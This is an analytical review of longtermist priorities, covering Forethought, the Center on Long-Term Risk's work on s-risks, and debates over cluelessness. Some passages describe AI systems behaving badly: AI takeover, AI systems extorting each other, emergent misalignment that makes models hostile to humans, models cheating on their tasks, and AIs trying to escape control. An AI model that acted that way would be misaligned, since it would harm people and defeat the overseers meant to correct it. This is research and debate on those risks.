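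In May 2026, MacAskill estimated a less than 1% chance that an event this century would stop Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars. This estimate excludes most AI takeovers, because the AI systems would spread to the stars instead. MacAskill also thought the human species was more likely than not to survive a takeover, since AI systems would need almost no resources to keep some people alive.

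It would be a mistake to use an S above 99% and the ratio of 9,801, because the definition behind these figures counts a takeover by worthless AI as a bad future that humanity's successors survive to create. Alignment research then becomes work on flourishing, and the *Supplement* explicitly rejects winning the argument by relabelling takeover prevention in this way.

### Leaving the work to later AI

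If people keep control of superintelligent AI, it may solve many of these problems better than anyone could now. Dickens used a similar argument to leave most such work out of his review. MacAskill and Trammell accept that this often makes early work much less valuable, but think it can be worth doing even if its value falls by 90%. Applying that reduction to the scale ratio alone would lower it from 36 to 3.6.

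Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* replies that some decisions will come before AI can help, and that some solutions are possible only in advance. For example, countries may agree to share power while none of them knows who will lead in AI, but the eventual leader would have little reason to agree. The paper also suggests removing rules that make advanced AI needlessly difficult for governments to use, so that AI can help sooner.

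This is a good case for work on coups, which could happen before superintelligence exists, and for influencing the character of AI systems that companies are already training. It is a weaker case for deciding now how to divide distant galaxies. The precedent set by asteroid mining might matter, but a superintelligent adviser could recommend ignoring it.

The same issue arose in the April 2026 discussion, when a participant asked why Forethought did not support pausing AI development immediately. A pause would give people time to study moral questions and to make AI better at philosophy. The reply was that a pause might do ten times as much good for such problems once AI could help with them, so an international pause in two years would be better than one now. If that is right, philosophical research today also achieves much less than the same research would later, unless it affects a decision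 that cannot wait.

### Whether the effects would last

Hutchinson, herself a longtermist, doubts that people can predictably influence anything over very long periods except extinction, because most effects fade. She accepts that AI might change this, for instance by letting a dictator live indefinitely, but notes that new technology has tended to upset balances of power. She now gives somewhat more weight to risks other than extinction, though she worries that she is partly following fashion.

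MacAskill and Guive Assadi defend the opposite view in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They think this century is at least as likely to lock in particular values, institutions or distributions of power as to bring extinction. AI systems could enforce an institution's rules indefinitely. If settlers can easily defend a star system against attack, whoever arrives first might also keep it for good. Hutchinson questioned a similar claim in the discussion of her post, because faster spacecraft built later could overtake the first ones.

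Another participant in that discussion, Ben Millwood, pointed out that preventing extinction has permanent benefits only if the risk later falls and stays low, as the time of perils hypothesis predicts. If humanity becomes safe by spreading through space, that spread may also preserve people's ideas and institutions. This weakens Hutchinson's distinction, although a species could survive for a billion years while its values changed completely.

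Vasco Grilo also pointed out that contributing to a permanent change may not have a permanent effect. Even if the European Union's ban on battery cages for hens lasted forever, a donation to the campaign might only have brought it forward by 3 to 10 years. Forethought therefore has to show that a given safeguard against a coup would not have arrived in time anyway. This is easier to believe if there is a short period in which someone could seize power irreversibly.

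MacAskill and Assadi also argue that always putting survival first can do harm. *Against Maxipok*, their summary of the paper, gives the example of a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but permanently reduce the value of the future by 5%. If F is the value of a future in which humanity survives without this government, the expected value of the future is 0.99 × F without the government and 0.95 × F with it, so the safer option is about 4% worse.

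Bostrom's Maxipok rule is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Responding to criticism of the rule, Owen Cotton-Barratt objected in a comment that Bostrom had offered it as a rule of thumb. One exception does not show that people would make better decisions without the rule, and they would need a practical alternative. In the world-government example, the government causes a 5% loss of value. A real policymaker would have to guess that figure, and the government would be worth having if the loss were under 1%.

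### Disagreement about a good future

Nearly everyone would prefer not to die in a catastrophe, but people agree much less on what would make the future good. A reader of *Against Maxipok* thought the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do anything that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on values or how to make decisions.

Moorhouse describes two views that both oppose an AI catastrophe. One holds that a great future remains recognisably human, while the other holds that humanity should give way to worthy successors with quite different values. This disagreement matters in practice for AI rights. One reader of the launch post worried that AI systems with rights would outnumber people and effectively disempower them. Another answered that a world full of happy digital beings would be a flourishing one. A law granting AI systems rights might therefore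 raise F on one view and lower it on the other.

Forethought proposes aiming for what MacAskill calls viatopia, a state from which society can guide itself towards a very good future without choosing one in advance. In viatopia, existential risk would be very low, many moral views could thrive, and people would make major decisions carefully. This aim is useful where society might otherwise make an irreversible mistake, because people with opposing ideals can all support keeping their options open. It is less useful for AI rights, where refusing to decide leaves any AI systems that can suffer without protection.

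Even spreading power widely might not make a great future more likely. Suppose that a great future requires two things to go right, and each has a 50% chance. Both go right 25% of the time if different groups decide them independently, but 50% of the time if one ruler, who either understands what matters or doesn't, decides both. MacAskill raised this kind of argument in the launch discussion and felt torn about it, despite his strong prior in favour of liberal and decentralised institutions. A funder who found it persuasive could not assume that preventing the concentration of power, the top priority in MacAskill's survey, would raise F.

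## The Center on Long-Term Risk: priorities when preventing suffering comes first

Forethought's model assumes that a future in which humanity survives is good on average. Brian Tomasik, who co-founded the Center on Long-Term Risk, had doubted this for years. He put his first essays on utilitarianism online in June 2006 and renamed the collection "Essays on Reducing Suffering" in 2008, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*. *Risks of astronomical future suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) argued that settling space would probably increase total suffering. The center began in 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute, set up to study such dangers, and changed its name in 2020.

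### Suffering-focused ethics and s-risks

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that put preventing suffering ahead of creating happiness. In *Our Mission*, the institute's former statement of purpose, Gloor held that even large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering, such as torture or severe depression. Aaron Bergman, in the essay that came first in *‘Essays on Longtermism’ Competition Winners*, argued for the stronger view that no amount of happiness can make up for some kinds of suffering.

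The Center's main concern is s-risks, which David Althaus and Lukas Gloor defined in 2016 as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". In *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni divides them into three kinds. Incidental s-risks are side effects of pursuing some other goal, agential ones come from deliberate harm, and natural ones arise without anyone's involvement.

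Factory farming is the usual model for incidental suffering. Gloor points out that people have kinder attitudes to animals than they had in medieval times but harm vastly more of them, because technology made large-scale farming cheap. A civilisation spread across many star systems could cause suffering on a far larger scale, even if nobody wanted it.

An s-risk doesn't have to threaten most of the future's value. If an event added 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future with 10³⁵ happy ones, only about one in ten billion beings would be unhappy, but their suffering would far exceed all the suffering in history so far.

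### How the weight on suffering changes the ranking

The following made-up example has three possible futures. A weight of 10 means that a unit of suffering counts as much as ten units of happiness.

| Future | Happiness | Suffering | Value at weight 1 | Value at weight 10 | Value at weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 100 | 2 | 98 | 80 | −100 |
| Empty, after extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
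| Vast suffering | 0 | 500 | −500 | −5,000 | −50,000 |

Suppose a donor can fund one of two projects. The first cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point, but 1% of the futures it saves contain vast suffering. The second cuts the risk of vast suffering by 0.1 percentage points and raises the chance of a good future by the same amount.

| Project | Gain at weight 1 | Gain at weight 10 | Gain at weight 100 |
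|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction | 0.92 | 0.29 | −6.0 |
| Prevent vast suffering | 0.60 | 5.1 | 50 |

The probabilities are the same in every column. With equal weights, preventing extinction is about 50% better than preventing vast suffering. At a weight of 10, preventing vast suffering is 17 times better, and at a weight of 100, preventing extinction does harm.

The ranking changes at a weight of only about 1.6, so someone with fairly ordinary values might also prefer the second project. But if the worst future contains 50 units of suffering instead of 500, the ranking changes at a weight of about 12. Nobody has good evidence for either amount of suffering, or for the probabilities.

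The strongest suffering-focused views imply that an empty universe is better than a good future containing any extreme suffering, which many people regard as a reason to reject them. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, examines astronomical suffering and extinction together, partly because measures against one may increase the risk of the other.

### How AI could cause vast suffering

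The Center has focused on AI because a superintelligent system could settle space quickly and preserve its goals for thousands or millions of years. Such systems might cause suffering on a vast scale in three main ways.

The first is conflict between AI systems, which may fight or try to extort concessions from one another if their goals are incompatible. If one system aims to prevent suffering, for example, another could threaten to cause it. Such conflict could happen even if every system did exactly what its owners wanted, so solving alignment would not remove the danger.

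Malevolent actors are another concern. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a separate organisation that Tomasik also advises, worries about leaders with "Dark Tetrad" traits (psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and sadism). Advanced AI might allow such a dictator to stay in power permanently. AI systems could also acquire spiteful preferences in training.

The third is a near miss in alignment. An AI that learns most human values but gets an important one wrong might create enormous numbers of minds that can suffer and treat them badly, whereas an AI that cares about nothing human may have little reason to create such minds. On this argument, partial success at alignment could be worse than complete failure, though it is hard to say how likely such an error is.

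### What the Center works on now

Until recently the Center mostly did conceptual research. Clifton, then its executive director, listed commitment races among its main subjects for 2023. In a commitment race, each side hurries to bind itself to a tough position before the other can, like two drivers in a game of chicken who each rush to throw away the steering wheel and crash if both do it.

The proposed remedy is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever would have happened without it. Suppose two AI systems are dividing 100 units of resources. There is an 80% chance that they agree and take 50 each, and a 20% chance that they fight and end up with 20 each. Each system can expect 44 units (80% × 50 + 20% × 20). If they agree in advance to settle any breakdown by a less destructive method that leaves each with 40, each can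 expect 48.

The change is safe only if the systems bargain as they would have without it. If a breakdown would be less harmful, they may make tougher demands, and if talks then fail 60% of the time, each system is back to 44. The Center has studied when AI systems would fail to adopt such arrangements by default, and when promoting the arrangements might undermine them.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* announced a shift towards experiments on language models. Many promising ways to reduce s-risks depend on AI companies, government safety institutes and the wider safety field, so the Center wanted a reputation for research among those groups. It considered three subjects: the "personas" that models develop, how models behave in long interactions with one another, and how to make AI useful for strategic research. It planned to choose based on tractability, its team's skills and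 the scope for collaboration.

The Center on Long-Term Risk chose to prioritise work on model personas. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes the Center's part in discovering emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it malicious much more generally. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start to express hostility to humans. The Center's staff also led work on a simple remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, the developer adds an instruction to behave badly, so that the model learns to misbehave when instructed rather than in general. Anthropic later found that this also prevented the misalignment that results when models learn to cheat on their tasks.

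The persona research most closely connected to s-risks is unpublished work on whether training on constant-sum games, where one player's gain is always another's loss, makes models spiteful. The rest is useful to anyone who wants well-behaved AI, which makes it easier to find partners but also more likely that somebody else would have done the work anyway.

The Center planned to turn safe Pareto improvements into specific requests to AI companies in 2026. A third programme, strategic readiness, studies when it would be safe to act on the other two and how doing so might backfire. Much of this work is not public, so outsiders cannot judge how well the Center has answered its own doubts.

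Several other priorities have shrunk or disappeared. In its plans for 2021, the Center on Long-Term Risk made malevolence its second focus area, but human malevolence is not among its main programmes for 2025 or 2026. Neither of the two rejected candidates for the experimental agenda became a programme. The Center also cut back its community building, mainly because people left. Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025, and one of the two successors left that August. It kept its summer fellowship, with four fellows, and planned to hire a community coordinator in 2026.

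The Center sought $400,000 in donations for its 2026 budget, compared with $770,000 for 2024. The 2026 figure is about 0.04% of what Coefficient Giving expected to spend that year on technical safety, security and field-building. By that measure, s-risk work is clearly neglected, but this does not show that more money would achieve much.

### Agreement with other work on AI risk

The Center and people who mainly fear an AI takeover both want to prevent malicious AI, so they can support much of the same research on personas. They disagree more about what to do if control fails. Someone who thinks a takeover destroys nearly all value has little reason to care how the AI systems treat one another afterwards. The Center cares because their treatment of one another could determine whether the future is empty or full of suffering. It values bargaining methods that avoid conflict whether or not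 control fails.

The two groups may also disagree about alignment research. Both should welcome it if it prevents near misses. But if its main effect is to replace an indifferent AI with one that serves human goals well, the suffering-focused case for it depends on whether people would create less suffering than the indifferent AI would.

Tomasik recommended making a spacefaring future less likely to contain vast suffering, rather than opposing other people's hopes of settling space, because many people care deeply about those hopes. The earlier example shows why this can make sense even at a weight of 100. At that weight, preventing a spacefaring future would be worth 599 units, and halving its risk of vast suffering would be worth about 250. But someone with equal weights would lose 92 units from the first and gain 3 from the second. If a campaign against space settlement has a 0.1% chance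 of success and a campaign for safeguards has a 10% chance, the campaign for safeguards is about 40 times as valuable to the suffering-focused donor.

The Center for Reducing Suffering compares the future to a lottery. Preventing extinction is like buying more tickets, and reducing s-risks is like improving the average ticket. People who disagree about how many tickets to buy can still agree to improve them. This argument for cooperation is weaker when a safeguard requires giving up something that others value, such as rapid growth or the freedom to create digital minds.

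### Simple and complex cluelessness

Gloor warned that it is hard even to ensure that an action reduces suffering instead of increasing it. Anyone who wants to improve the far future faces the same difficulty, which philosophers call cluelessness. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves distinguishes a simple version from a complex one.

If you help an old woman across the road, you slightly delay her, yourself and other people, and some of them conceive different children as a result. Those children's actions affect still more people, and so on for centuries. We have no reason to expect these effects to fade or cancel out. If an action has 10,000 independent effects, each worth +1 or −1 with equal probability, their total will be about 80 away from zero on average. Nobody can know whether helping the woman turned out for the best.

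Greaves thinks this poses little problem for decisions based on expected value. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a future dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. These possibilities cancel out when we estimate the effects beforehand, even though the actual effects will not, so the decision depends on the visible benefit to her.

Complex cluelessness arises when there are real reasons on both sides of a question and they are not symmetrical. Saving children with bednets, for example, changes the size of later populations, because the children grow up to have families and because lower child mortality affects birth rates. There are serious arguments that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, and the total effect could be larger than the benefit to the children. There is no agreed way to weigh these arguments. Grantmakers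 face a similar kind of uncertainty about whether AI regulation helps or harms.

One response is to represent a belief by a set of probabilities instead of a single number. Suppose a donor can say only that a slowdown in AI has a 40% to 60% chance of being beneficial. A campaign for a slowdown is worth 100 units if the slowdown is beneficial and −100 if it isn't. A training programme is worth 5 units either way.

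| Chance that a slowdown is beneficial | Expected value of the campaign | Expected value of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −20 | 5 |
| 50% | 0 | 5 |
| 60% | 20 | 5 |

The campaign is better if the chance is above 52.5% and worse if it is below. Under a rule called maximality, one option ranks above another only if it is better on every probability in the set, so neither ranks higher here. The options are not tied, because improving the campaign by one unit would break a tie. That improvement would only lower the threshold to 52%, and the donor still could not rank them.

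Greaves is unsure how deep the problem goes. People choosing a degree, a job or whether to have children also face strong reasons that they cannot weigh precisely, and few are paralysed by it. Either donors worry too much about the same difficulty, or imprecise probabilities do not explain their worry.

### The argument from unawareness

Anthony DiGiovanni, who also wrote the Center's guide to s-risks, set out a more radical argument in a series of essays in 2025. His summary, *Cluelessness* (2026), which shares a title with Greaves's paper, has three premises:

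1. To prefer one action to another for the good of everyone, we need reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to reason through all the possibilities, would judge its total consequences better.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we cannot say what that idealised self would judge.
3. Our understanding of the consequences across all of space and time is that coarse.

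So concern for everyone's welfare gives us no reason to prefer one action over another. With ordinary uncertainty, we know the possible outcomes but not which will happen, whereas with unawareness, we don't know what all the possible outcomes are or what they would involve. For instance, someone who had never heard of the alignment problem might favour building superintelligence quickly to prevent other disasters.

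DiGiovanni tests the idea on AI control, which means limiting the damage an AI system can do even if it is trying to escape oversight. In one example, control research lowers the chance of rogue AI taking over and settling space by two percentage points. Of those two points, one goes to a future under benevolent humans, 0.1 goes to a future under malevolent humans and 0.9 goes to other outcomes. The rogue AI's future is worth 0.7 units, the malevolent humans' future is worth −0.2 and the other outcomes are worth zero. If the benevolent humans' future is worth 2 units, the research raises expected value by 0.0058 units. If that future is worth only 0.2 units, the research lowers expected value by 0.0122.

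The second result requires a future run by rogue AI to be better than one run by benevolent humans, which many readers will reject. But another of his examples gives the takeover no value, and control research still does harm there if it raises the risk of takeover by half a point, perhaps by making companies complacent. To dismiss the argument, a funder also has to rule out this kind of backfire or show that it is unlikely enough.

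Greaves and MacAskill think no reasonable set of probabilities is wide enough to undermine the case for reducing AI risk. DiGiovanni replies that they underestimate how easily such work can backfire. The example ranges are his own rough guesses, so they mainly illustrate how the net effect could switch between good and bad. They give weaker support to the claim that the evidence leaves the direction open.

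### Using best guesses

The simplest reply is to choose a number anyway, since doing nothing is also a choice. Carl Shulman rejects imprecise probabilities because he thinks vaguer estimates lead to worse decisions. Another critic, Lewis, argues that if people can beat chance on hard geopolitical questions, they can probably also beat chance at judging which actions tend to be better. Even a slight advantage would be enough. A donor whose best guess is 55% should value the slowdown campaign at 10 units, twice as much as the training programme.

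DiGiovanni answers that forecasters can regularly check geopolitical forecasts against events and correct them, but can never do this with guesses about the whole future. Those guesses may instead reflect whatever ideas happen to interest the people making them. MacAskill's reply to butterfly effects is that unknown harms and benefits cancel in expectation. This works for simple cluelessness, but DiGiovanni objects that each newly discovered consideration is also evidence about those still unknown, so there is no reason to expect the unknown ones to balance exactly.

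Critics also argue that refusing to rank options can leave a donor worse off. Our donor could swap the training programme for the campaign, because neither ranks higher, and then swap the campaign for a slightly worse programme worth 4 units. Both swaps are permissible, but together they lose the donor one unit with no gain in return. DiGiovanni rejects the assumption that each choice must ignore earlier ones, so a donor who remembers the first swap can refuse the second. Using best guesses avoids this problem, but it gives a donor who says 51% no reason to defer to one who says 55%, or the reverse, even though the two would fund different projects.

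In *Results*, Aldred and Tremlett (2026) reported on a competition that drew 76 essays critiquing the argument. The winner, Elliott Thornley, accepted imprecise probabilities but argued that they still rule some options out. Suppose a project to speed up AI is worth 20, 0 and −20 units at the three probabilities in the table, the reverse of the slowdown campaign, and a third project is worth −5 at all three. Tossing a coin to choose between speeding AI up and slowing it down has an expected value of zero at every probability, so it beats the third project. This justifies preferring the coin toss to the third project, but it does not settle whether the donor should speed AI up or slow it down.

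Magnus Vinding, who came joint second, proposed degrees of preference. His example measure divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. The programme beats the campaign by 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25. If the donor's range were 45% to 65%, the campaign would win by 0.25. The measure gives an answer when maximality doesn't, but it depends on the edges of the range, which one judge considered hopelessly fuzzy.

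The judges said in *Results* that the essays had not significantly changed their minds. This is weak evidence that the argument is sound, because one judge was DiGiovanni and another was Clifton, who had helped develop it. A prize of up to $50,000 remains open.

### Robust actions and learning

Others suggest actions that seem good in almost any future, such as promoting peace, wisdom and cooperation. Tomasik imagines an altruist in 1800 who could not have foreseen AI but might have guessed correctly that these things would help. The Center's interest in cooperation is appealing for a similar reason.

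DiGiovanni accepts that past success is some evidence, but thinks it is too weak. Two centuries of human affairs may be a poor guide to superintelligent systems spreading through space. Even over those two centuries, the record looks worse once it includes the later rise of factory farming, which a stable civilisation helped make possible. A reader of his summary still doubted that the possible harms of promoting wisdom and cooperation could outweigh the obvious benefits. But supporters of robust action need to explain why those benefits reliably indicate the total effect, when even the safest-looking projects may have consequences nobody has considered.

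The last common suggestion is that donors invest in learning, by saving money and paying for research so that better-informed successors can decide. This approach is close to the Center's strategic readiness programme and is attractive because it postpones choices that might be irreversible.

But money saved for later might have paid for an urgent project that would have worked, and research can direct people's attention to the wrong ideas. If advanced AI arrives within a few years, there may be little time to use what anyone learns. It is also unclear when to stop learning and act. Gloor wrote that the institute would end its research and spend its remaining money on action once more study was unlikely to change its conclusions, but someone who accepts DiGiovanni's argument may never reach a conclusion to act on.

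*A case for ignoring unawareness* discusses a more pragmatic response, which is to assume the argument is wrong, because if it is right there is no good reason to do anything else. DiGiovanni replies that people have other reasons for acting, including honesty and compassion, which still apply even if impartial calculation fails. Someone who feels those reasons strongly might help people nearby instead of working on the far future.

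Another approach, called bracketing, sets aside only the effects that nobody can judge. A donor might fund bednets because they clearly save children, without claiming to know their effect on later centuries. In the version that shared second place in the competition, the donor considers each affected person separately and counts only those for whom the effect is clearly good or bad. This seems to favour near-term help over most work on the far future. However, a donation to bednets will also help some future people and harm others, and DiGiovanni doubts that bracketing can settle whether the benefits outweigh the harms.
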